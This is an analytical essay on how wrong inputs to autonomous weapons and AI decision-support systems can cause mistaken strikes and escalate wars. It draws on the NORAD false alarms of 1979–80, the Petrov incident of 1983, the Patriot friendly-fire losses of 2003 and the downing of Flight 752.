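# Autonomous weapons and the risk that wrong information escalates a war

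## What AI-enabled weapons are told, and how wars escalate

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions to people, who formally decide. Armed forces already use both. Some air defence systems can fire on an incoming missile without waiting for an operator, and some writers count even landmines as autonomous weapons, so an autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on an American decision-support system, the Maven Smart System, in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, both to identify priority targets and to help choose weapons for them. The term "AI-enabled weapon" covers autonomous weapons and weapons that people aim with the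 help of decision-support software.

All of these systems work from inputs, meaning anything that people supply before or during use, including data, labels, images, categories of target, thresholds, search areas, and orders. If an input is wrong, the weapon may hit something its users did not intend to hit, and those attacked may think the strike was deliberate and retaliate. Whether wars escalate in this way is an empirical question, and it is harder to answer than it looks because a mistaken attack can kill many people without changing the course of a war.

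### From data to strike

If the American armed forces suspected an enemy of storing attack drones in a warehouse outside a port town, they would follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the manual on joint targeting, in deciding whether to strike it. Before anyone has looked at the warehouse, a commander provides the first input by setting objectives, ranking the kinds of target that matter and defining criteria for identifying them. If drone storage ranks high, analysts look for drone stores.

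Suppose satellite images show lorries arriving at a site at night. An analyst opens an electronic folder for intelligence, plans and legal notes on the site, and links it to an identification code in a national database. *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's standards for developing targets, allowed only accounts with a particular code to create, update or delete records in the controlled part of the military target database then in use. Other analysts could request a change, which a responsible office then reviewed. This guards against careless edits, but an analyst who learns that the drones have gone may have to wait for somebody else to correct the record.

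The next step is classification, the judgement of what the building is. An analyst can do this by eye, while a machine-learning system compares the building with examples in its training data. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report that pairs a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel with the ICRC's comments, gives the example of software that might identify a missile by how closely it matches objects labelled "missile" in its training data. People supplied those labels, perhaps years earlier and with another country in mind. People also set the threshold, the degree of match at which the software reports a find. Lowering the threshold finds more of the real drone stores but also produces more false positives, which are people, objects or signals wrongly classed as targets or threats.

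If the warehouse passes, staff work out what it contributes to the enemy's war effort and how easily a strike would disable it, then add it to a list of candidates. Intelligence agencies may then vet the target, checking whether the file describes its function correctly and whether civilians also use it. To avoid overstretching the agencies, the manual reserves vetting for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' findings. The target that most needs vetting may never be sent to them, because everybody wrongly believes it is straightforward.

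A board or similar body then validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep, and should continuously update, a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, religious sites, embassies and other protected places. In practice the list protects a building only if somebody has added it, although the law protects the building either way.

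Units then nominate the warehouse for attack in a given period. Specialists match a weapon to it, determine the aimpoint's coordinates and estimate the likely harm to civilians, which requires figures on how many people live nearby. Finally, the joint force commander approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list in which the warehouse is one of many targets. By then, staff have condensed the warehouse's folder into a brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the whole plan.

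The last check comes at the strike itself, when the attackers must positively identify the target by observing it, for instance by sight or through its electronic signals. This can catch a wrong coordinate, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake about what the target is used for, since a crew that expects a warehouse and sees one learns nothing about what is inside.

That slow route can take weeks or months. For targets that appear suddenly, the manual has a faster sequence of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A single aircraft with sensors and weapons may complete most of these steps after a much shortened approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that forces may strike such targets with less detailed information about them.

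Software speeds up both routes. Holland Michel cites estimates that the work of finding, recognising and analysing a target could shrink from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. The average doesn't measure how long anyone studied a given target, because many people work in parallel and some target folders may have been ready for years. But old folders may be out of date, and more strikes mean more mistakes if the error rate stays the same. At an error rate of 2%, for example, striking 1,000 targets instead of 100 would raise the number of wrong strikes from two to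 20.

### Four ways an input can be wrong

Errors enter this process by different doors. Four invented examples:

- Out of date: the drones left the warehouse in spring, a furniture maker moved in, and the database still lists a drone store.
- Mislabelled: someone preparing training images tags milk tankers as military fuel trucks.
- Right but misread by the system: a camera delivers a sharp picture of a surveyor with a tripod, and the software classes it as a man with a rocket launcher.
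- Planted by an opponent: soldiers park plywood missile launchers beside a clinic and let a reconnaissance drone film them.

The distinction matters because a check that catches one of these errors may miss another. A new picture, or a phone call to someone in the town, can expose the outdated entry. New pictures won't correct the error about the milk tankers as long as everybody trusts the label, so somebody has to recheck the evidence behind it. A person can spot the surveyor's tripod if the display shows the picture and not just a score. The plywood launchers are the hardest case because the opponent built them to survive inspection, and the best defence is a source that the opponent does not control. The ICRC recommends designing decision-support systems so that users can check an output against another source of information. That works only if the sources are independent, so two reports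 that copied the same database entry should count as one.

Machine learning makes such errors harder to trace. Older, rule-based software always gives the same output for the same input, so an engineer can trace a mistake to the rule that caused it. The ICRC warns that a system that learns from examples may fail in ways no test anticipated, and that one error can cascade through every later function. Its training data can also become outdated, as a building's record can, and this happens quickly when an adversary deliberately changes its behaviour.

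### Approving an attack and watching one

Decision-support systems keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack. Supervised autonomous weapons have a human on the loop, meaning that the system attacks unless a person stops it. In principle, the two arrangements are very different. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe the difference as one between direct and indirect risk. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it.

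Users of an autonomous weapon make their judgements before they activate it, when they set the target types, area and duration, and those judgements can become outdated while the weapon is still operating. Decision-support software, by contrast, can influence people at almost any stage, from the first list of targets to the damage assessment afterwards.

In use, a decision-support system can differ very little from an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun point to the American Patriot air defence missile, which has a manual mode and an "auto-fire" mode. In manual mode the system detects and selects a target, and the operator decides whether to engage it. In auto-fire mode the system engages it alone. If the operator in manual mode has only a symbol marked hostile, a few seconds and no second source, pressing the button expresses little more than trust in the system. An operator who supervises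 auto-fire and can stop it has the same information and the same few seconds. In Blanchard and Bruun's view, speed and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it) can turn a decision-support system into a de facto autonomous weapon, whose operator exercises "only nominal oversight". The ICRC adds that one piece of software may merge several steps that separate people used to carry out. The person at the end then decides only whether to rely on the software, which becomes harder to judge as the software takes over more steps.

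The one remaining difference is that an attack goes ahead if a person on the loop does nothing, but not if a person in the loop does nothing. Keeping a person in the loop is therefore a real safeguard when the operator is distracted or in doubt, but it offers little protection when the operator is confident and wrong.

People would not necessarily do better without the software. Analysts get tired and overlook things, and the ICRC accepts that decision-support systems could help commanders take in more information and so reduce the danger to civilians. Much depends on whether the person approving a target has time, some independent knowledge of it and the practical freedom to refuse. States disagree about how much of this should be required for human control.

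The law of armed conflict places obligations on people. The principle of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilian objects or civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and decide on attacks to do everything feasible to avoid or reduce harm to civilians, including verifying that the target is a military one.

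A commander who applies these rules conscientiously to a false record can still destroy the furniture workshop. For that reason, the ICRC doubts that anyone can meet the legal obligation by relying on a single output of a single system. It is less clear when the target must be verified. *Target Selection by Machines*, an essay from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, stresses that selection has many stages, so where one thinks it takes place also determines when the target must be verified and whether the operator or the system must do it. The timing matters for the warehouse because even a careful check in March would not show how the building is used in September.

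### How wars escalate

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a standard account of escalation published in 2008 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. More violence is not always escalation, and one side may see a threshold that the other does not. In 1995, for example, NATO planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air defence target in western Bosnia only because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles in the campaign as a major escalation.

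Vertical escalation intensifies a war through new weapons or new categories of target. Horizontal escalation spreads it to more places or draws in more parties. One act can do both, as when bombers move towards an enemy capital they had previously left alone.

How escalation comes about matters more for the question of wrong inputs. Escalation is deliberate when a government or commander knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage or send a signal, as Germany did in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare. An opponent can try to deter such a step with threats.

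Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as crossing a line. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after their side had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China did intervene, and two more years of war followed. *Dangerous Thresholds* points out that threats do little to prevent this kind of escalation, because the side that escalates does not realise it is doing so. That side needs information about where the other's limits lie.

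Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or a strike on the wrong target. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London because of a navigation error. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night. According to RAND, that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the bombing campaign against British cities.

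A strike that follows from a wrong input is usually an accident in this sense, but the response to it can be entirely deliberate. The categories also blur when leaders escalate in response to an attack that never took place. In August 1964, two days after North Vietnamese patrol boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin, that ship and another spent hours defending themselves against further attacks that were not happening. Acting deliberately but partly on false information, the United States bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities, and Congress passed a resolution authorising the president to use force in defence of South Vietnam.

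### From a wrong input to a wider war

Wrong information given to an AI-enabled weapon could escalate a war. The weapon, or the people using it, could attack the wrong target, and the side attacked could believe the attack was intended and retaliate before anyone can correct the error. The later steps can happen without computers, as the London raid of 1940 shows, but AI might speed up the sequence. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argue in a 2025 SIPRI paper, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, that even AI outside nuclear forces may shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and so make miscalculation more likely.

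Accuracy may also add to the risk of escalation. In the Second World War, bombing was so imprecise that attacks on factories almost invariably struck the cities around them. Precision weapons have changed expectations, and *Dangerous Thresholds* observes that such progress creates new escalation thresholds. Precision probably also makes an honest mistake harder to believe. A missile that hits the exact centre of the wrong building looks as if it was aimed there, and in a sense it was, because the attacker chose that building by mistake.

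Several things can keep wrong information from escalating a war. Verification can catch the error before it leads to an attack. A delay before the attack or the retaliation gives a correction time to arrive. If the two sides can communicate, the attacker can admit the error, though the victim still has to believe an enemy in the middle of a war. Even a victim that believes the attack was deliberate may hold back because it expects to lose too much by retaliating or lacks the means. A mistaken strike may also not escalate the war if strikes of that kind are already routine.

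There is a good case that these brakes usually work. CNAS (2024), another Washington research institute, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation, although incidents can escalate a crisis. This argument applies less to the escalation of wars already under way, and the Gulf of Tonkin shows that authorisation is a poor safeguard when the leaders who give it have been misinformed. *Dangerous Thresholds* also draws on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who documented a number of accidents with American nuclear forces during the Cold War. None of them got out of control, but some would have been far more dangerous during a crisis.

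## False attack warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Several times between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet officers saw a nuclear attack on their screens when nobody had launched one. The warning systems ran on ordinary computers and could not fire anything, but their operators, like users of modern decision-support systems, had to decide within minutes whether to believe the computer's output.

The American system used satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars to track the missile itself some minutes later. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and that centre's alternate in Maryland. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the system and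 reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the satellites and the radars watching for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's account of a submarine attack with the sensor data.

Ambiguous signals were common. In 1979 the posts held 78 telephone conferences about detections that might threaten North America, on top of 1,544 routine ones. Only four "threat assessment conferences", which brought in more senior officers, took place in 1979 and 1980. The highest-level conference, which would have included the president, had never been held.

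### A simulated attack on live screens

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, the command posts' screens showed a massive Soviet strike, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by the General Accounting Office for Congress, traced the false alarm to test scenario data that had inadvertently entered the live warning computers. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion. It says the computers were being tested with software that simulated an attack, which somehow reached the regular display. NORAD's commander later conceded that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

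*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a warning that convincingly resembled an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD's display included more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Operators began the procedures for a mass raid, and an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

Doubts arose within the first minute. Defence Secretary Harold Brown described them to President Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had found no submarine-launched missiles. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD assessed at eight minutes that no attack was under way. Brown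 wrote that the conference had dismissed the threat in under six minutes. The two figures may refer to different decisions.

By then ten fighters had been ordered into the air, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him. Launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, according to Forden. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but he also had better access to the facts.

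A famous story about this alarm is probably about a different one. In the version published by former CIA director Robert Gates, a call at 3 a.m. woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. He was a minute from telephoning the president when another call cancelled the warning of 2,200 missiles. The story cannot describe this alarm, which began at about nine in the morning. The hour and the number of missiles fit the night of 3 June 1980 better.

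The alarm put American aircraft in the air and led to a diplomatic quarrel, but no fighting. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter of "a tremendous danger". Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, thought this was the start of a propaganda campaign and argued for a sharp reply in his memo *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*. One State Department adviser found the final reply gratuitously insulting.

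Brown's memo also assured Carter that the error could not recur, because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes the first error to a radar computer that treated a simulated target as real, and the second to an operator in Australia who put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors quickly, and they had been briefed 72 hours before the second day's test. The rule had not kept false data out of the system, but the advance notice it required helped staff recognise the data as false. NORAD eventually moved its testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million.

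### The faulty chip

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its staff could not see the error.

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate centre's showed 9,000, a number that stray 2s do not explain. Nobody raised an alert. The next failure, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour. Hart and Goldwater and the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, give the sequence:

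- At about 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any. Within two minutes of the first warning SAC had nonetheless sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down. Six minutes after the first warning, it showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
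- After 12 minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles. The duty officer there called a conference, during which the count changed to 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.
- The duty officer then called a threat assessment conference. By that time every post believed the data were false, and Hart and Goldwater describe the step as a way of closing the incident.
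- The conference set off its own procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

On 6 June NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and it recurred. A software change meant to catch it failed to do so, and SAC's crews started their engines again. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day too, but the senators' list of such conferences omits it, and Brown describes only a lower-level conference.

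Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, but GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These assessments can both be true, because starting a bomber's engines is far less serious than sending it to attack, but the other side might still notice. When journalists asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one and start a chain reaction, a defence official would not rule it out.

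### Sunlight and five missiles

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported several missile launches from the United States. The satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. Forden explains that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected an unusual amount of sunlight towards the sensor. This time the sensor detected real light, but the system mistook it for missile launches.

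Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the monitoring bunker, judged the alarm false. He had been told repeatedly to expect a massive first strike, and later said that nobody starts a war with only five missiles.

Accounts of what Petrov did next differ. In Forden's, Petrov claimed to have refused to pass the alert to superiors. In others, Petrov reported it to them as a false alarm, which would mean that Petrov didn't stop the alert alone and that the superiors deserve some of the credit for accepting Petrov's judgement. Forden suggests that the high command may in any case have been unwilling to start a war because of a warning from a new and unusual system. Much of the story rests on interviews that Petrov gave years later, so it's hard to say how much depended on one person.

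Petrov's reasoning was sound, but it depended on the false warning showing only a few launches. Forden thinks that if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles by mistake. The Soviet Union later added satellites in another orbit, apparently to view the missile fields from a second angle.

### What a second sensor is worth

Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each give a false alarm on 1 day in 100. If their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in 10,000 days (1/100 × 1/100). A commander who waits for both alarms before acting will therefore face a false warning about once every 27 years, instead of the several a year faced by a commander who acts on either alarm alone.

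If both displays take their data from the same bad feed, however, they fail together, and the figure stays at 1 in 100. On 9 November 1979 the screens at several command posts agreed, but they all showed data from NORAD and so counted as only one source. The satellites and radars were separate sources because the test data had not passed through them.

Even partial dependence between two systems makes simultaneous false alarms much more likely. If each system gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100, and a tenth of those alarms come from a fault the two share, both will give false alarms on the same day roughly 1 day in 900. That is about eleven times as often as if they were independent.

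Requiring two warning systems to agree also increases the risk of missing a real attack. If each system would miss 1 real attack in 100, a rule that requires both will miss about 1 in 50. SAC could have lost its bombers on the ground if it missed an attack, so its duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of one. After June 1980, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed before alerting the crews under most conditions.

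### Did people save the day?

In the 1979 memo, Brown praised a design that put human judgement "in a position to override computer mistakes". The officers did judge well that day, but most of the credit belongs to the separate satellites and radars, which gave them good evidence. Without those sensors, they would have seen a realistic attack on every screen and had little reason to reject it.

In June 1980 the officers had more evidence to judge by. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons they disbelieved the warning: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The last two were luck, since a faulty chip that sent the same plausible number to every post would have left only the sensors to contradict the warning. People also prolonged the alarm. SAC started its engines on 6 June even though the same system had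 produced nonsensical numbers three days earlier, and a conference called to end the first incident led to another aircraft taking off.

Human doubt mattered most in 1983, when the false warning came from the satellites themselves and radar could not confirm or refute a launch until any missiles had risen above the horizon.

People need time to question a warning and check it against other sources. A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, but a submarine-launched one could take far less. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. Odom, who was on the conference call, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The formal judgement on 9 November took longer than those four or five minutes.

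The June 1980 alarms came after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike to varying degrees in 1983. Still, none of these alarms came during an open confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. This matters because the same alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If a real attack would always trigger both of the independent sensors described earlier, and the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm from both is real about 1% of the time. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm is real about 91% of the time. An officer who was right to wait on an ordinary day could reasonably believe the alarm in a crisis, and would sometimes be wrong. Scott Sagan argues that in a crisis, or during a Soviet missile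 test, commanders might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

### What AI would change

Governments disclose little about their specific plans to use AI in nuclear early warning. The general proposal is to use it to detect threats sooner and to combine more data than people can. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but these promises do not settle how software may shape the warnings that inform those decisions.

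The greatest danger is that officers could lose the ability to compare independent sensors, which exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. Software that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data into one assessment could be more accurate than any single source, but it would prevent that comparison if officers saw only the merged result. Separate AI systems for satellites and radar would not necessarily be independent, because they might share training data. No real mass nuclear attack has ever been recorded, so developers would have to rely heavily on simulations. A system trained that way might mistake the test scenario of November 1979 for a real attack.

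An automated system could strengthen or weaken human doubt. A well-designed one might have immediately flagged that 220 missiles could not have landed without any sensor detecting them, or recognised the effect of the sun's angle in 1983. But it might also have turned inconsistent data into a clear, high-confidence assessment, hiding the oddities that made officers suspicious. SIPRI warns that automation bias and the loss of operators' skills could lead to misidentified threats.

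Faster processing could give people more minutes to check a warning, if commanders do not use the time saved to respond sooner. In *AI in military decision-making* (2026), Garcia fears that the pace of AI-enabled operations in a crisis could push leaders to authorise a response before they understand the situation.

AI could also lead officers to count political tension twice when they judge whether an alarm is real. If the software takes in intelligence about an opponent's preparations, a crisis will raise its estimate of the probability that the alarm is real. An officer who knows about the crisis but not about that adjustment may then raise the estimate again. To avoid this, the officer would need to see what the sensor data alone show and how much the software has raised its estimate because of the crisis.

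## Air defences that fired on the wrong aircraft, 2003 and 2020

An air defence crew may have less than a minute to judge a warning, compared with the minutes available to the officers who watched for nuclear missiles. Air defence systems can also fire weapons, which the officers' computers could not. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down an airliner leaving Tehran with 176 people aboard. In all three cases, the crew was responding to what it wrongly believed was a missile.

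### Fixed rules and an automatic mode

A Patriot battery's radar follows objects in the air, and its computer keeps a record of each one, called a track. In 2003 the computer classified tracks by fixed rules that people had programmed. The rules covered an object's flight profile, such as its speed and path, and its response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio challenge from the battery that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. If a track met the criteria for a certain kind of missile, that missile's symbol appeared on the crew's screen.

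The crew's role then depended on the mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), which draws on Hawley's decades of work on air defence as a US Army psychologist. Semi-automatic mode kept a person in the loop, while automatic mode put the crew on the loop, with few ways to influence the system except by stopping a launch. The Army had adapted automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have tolerated a high risk of hitting the wrong object. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes were much easier to make.

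When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to control every step of an interception. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no losses, and Hawley thinks this success made the Army complacent. He wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automating air defence. After the 2003 losses, an Army investigator told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

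### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, coming straight at them. They challenged the track by IFF and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

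The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry, which blamed the accident partly on the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. The criteria covered the many types available worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado descending towards an airfield met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

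Identification failed on both sides. The Tornado's transponder had passed a check before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure, which the cockpit might not have displayed. There was a procedure for aircraft with broken transponders, but a crew unaware of the fault would not have known to follow it. The Patriot battery could send encrypted challenges, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. But if the transponder had no power, the codes would probably have made no difference.

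The computer used the missing reply as one of its criteria for classing the track as a missile, and the crew also used it to check that classification. They may have thought the hostile symbol and the unanswered challenge were independent pieces of evidence, when the symbol was partly based on the unanswered challenge.

The crew might have caught their mistake with information from an independent source. But their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

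Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado too, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. The crew could not have known that, and if the symbol had been right, waiting could have killed them. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also followed their rules of engagement, which the board found too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

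### An order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone switched it to ready.

According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track on 2 April. The tactical director at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. They were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile, but it did find the F/A-18. The Register (2004) names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

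The false track and the director's order were both wrong inputs, because the order had an effect the director did not intend. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thinks that unfair and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain they had fired on an aircraft.

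The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, suggests instead in its brief summary that the Patriot classified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. If so, a working identification system might have prevented the launch. It would not have done so in Hawley's account, because nobody was aiming at the aircraft.

### A Patriot under fire

Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot also mistakenly tracked an American fighter, an F-16, which bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board says the attackers took the battery for an enemy missile system.

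One wrong classification had led to a second, which led to an attack. The incident ended there because the battery and the fighter belonged to the same armed forces, so neither had a reason to retaliate once the mistake was clear. An enemy battery that survived such an attack would have had good reason to shoot back.

### Rare errors among thousands of flights

Patriots engaged 11 targets during the 30 days of the campaign. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, so the batteries shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. That rate would be higher if it covered only flights near a Patriot, but it would still look low. A crew that trusts the system because it almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile will overestimate how often it is right when it reports a missile.

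The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly. It had also done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Air defence systems also shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". The board recommended giving operators more control, because the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

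There was still a strong case for automation. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. After the second loss, the Air Force forbade the batteries to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile can hit its target before that approval is given. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

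Human control also requires a crew that can exercise it. The general who asked for Hawley's help after the losses described a crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but similar errors still occurred in its tests, especially when events departed from the script.

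### Flight 752

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two air bases in Iraq used by American and allied forces. It was retaliating for the American drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected the United States to hit back, and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force separate from the regular military, positioned mobile missile launchers around Tehran.

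The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) quotes the Guards' aerospace commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, as saying that the units were at the highest level of alert, with fingers "hovering over buttons to fire". He also said that the air defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times and warned every unit. No American strike came, so those detections were presumably false, but the warnings still gave crews reason to expect cruise missiles.

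Flight 752 took off for Kyiv at 6:12 a.m. West of the city, a crew was operating a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range missile launcher with its own radars. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) lists four errors and says that the aircraft would have been safe if any one of them had not occurred:

- After the launcher moved to a new position, its crew did not realign it correctly with north, which shifted every direction on the display by 107 degrees. The airliner was flying north-west from the airport, but it seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west, roughly the direction of Iraq.
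- The operator's message about the target did not reach the coordination centre.
- The operator classed the target as a threat.
- The operator fired without permission. The rules forbade this even if contact with the centre failed.

Iran's final report of March 2021 gave the radar's misalignment as 105 degrees. According to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021), it too blamed the misalignment and the operator.

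Hajizadeh said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. The timeline in the Government of Canada's report, which relies on Iranian figures, shows 43 seconds between detection and the first launch, 20 of them after the attempted call. The ten seconds may refer only to the final decision. Either way, the operator did not need time to deliberate, because the rule was not to fire if a call went unanswered. Half a minute after the first launch, the operator fired again after seeing that the target was still flying.

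Other people in Iran's military had the correct information. From about 4 a.m. they had to approve every departure from the airport so that air defences would not mistake an airliner for a target. Seventeen minutes before Flight 752 took off, they cleared it to start its engines. The aircraft followed its planned route with a working transponder. Iran has not shown that anybody passed the flight's details to the launcher. The launcher may also have been unable to read the transponder, because Russian military identification systems use a different frequency band from civilian ones.

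### Where Iran and Canada disagree

Both governments accept that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target, and Canada found no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the attack. They disagree about how far the blame extends beyond the operator.

The Canadian investigators argue that commanders should have noticed such a large misalignment. Nine flights had left the airport earlier that night, four of them after the launcher moved, by Iran's account, and all would have appeared in the wrong place. Iran says the launcher was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off. Canada finds that hard to believe of a unit on the highest alert, but its experts concede that switching off the radar would have made the error harder to detect.

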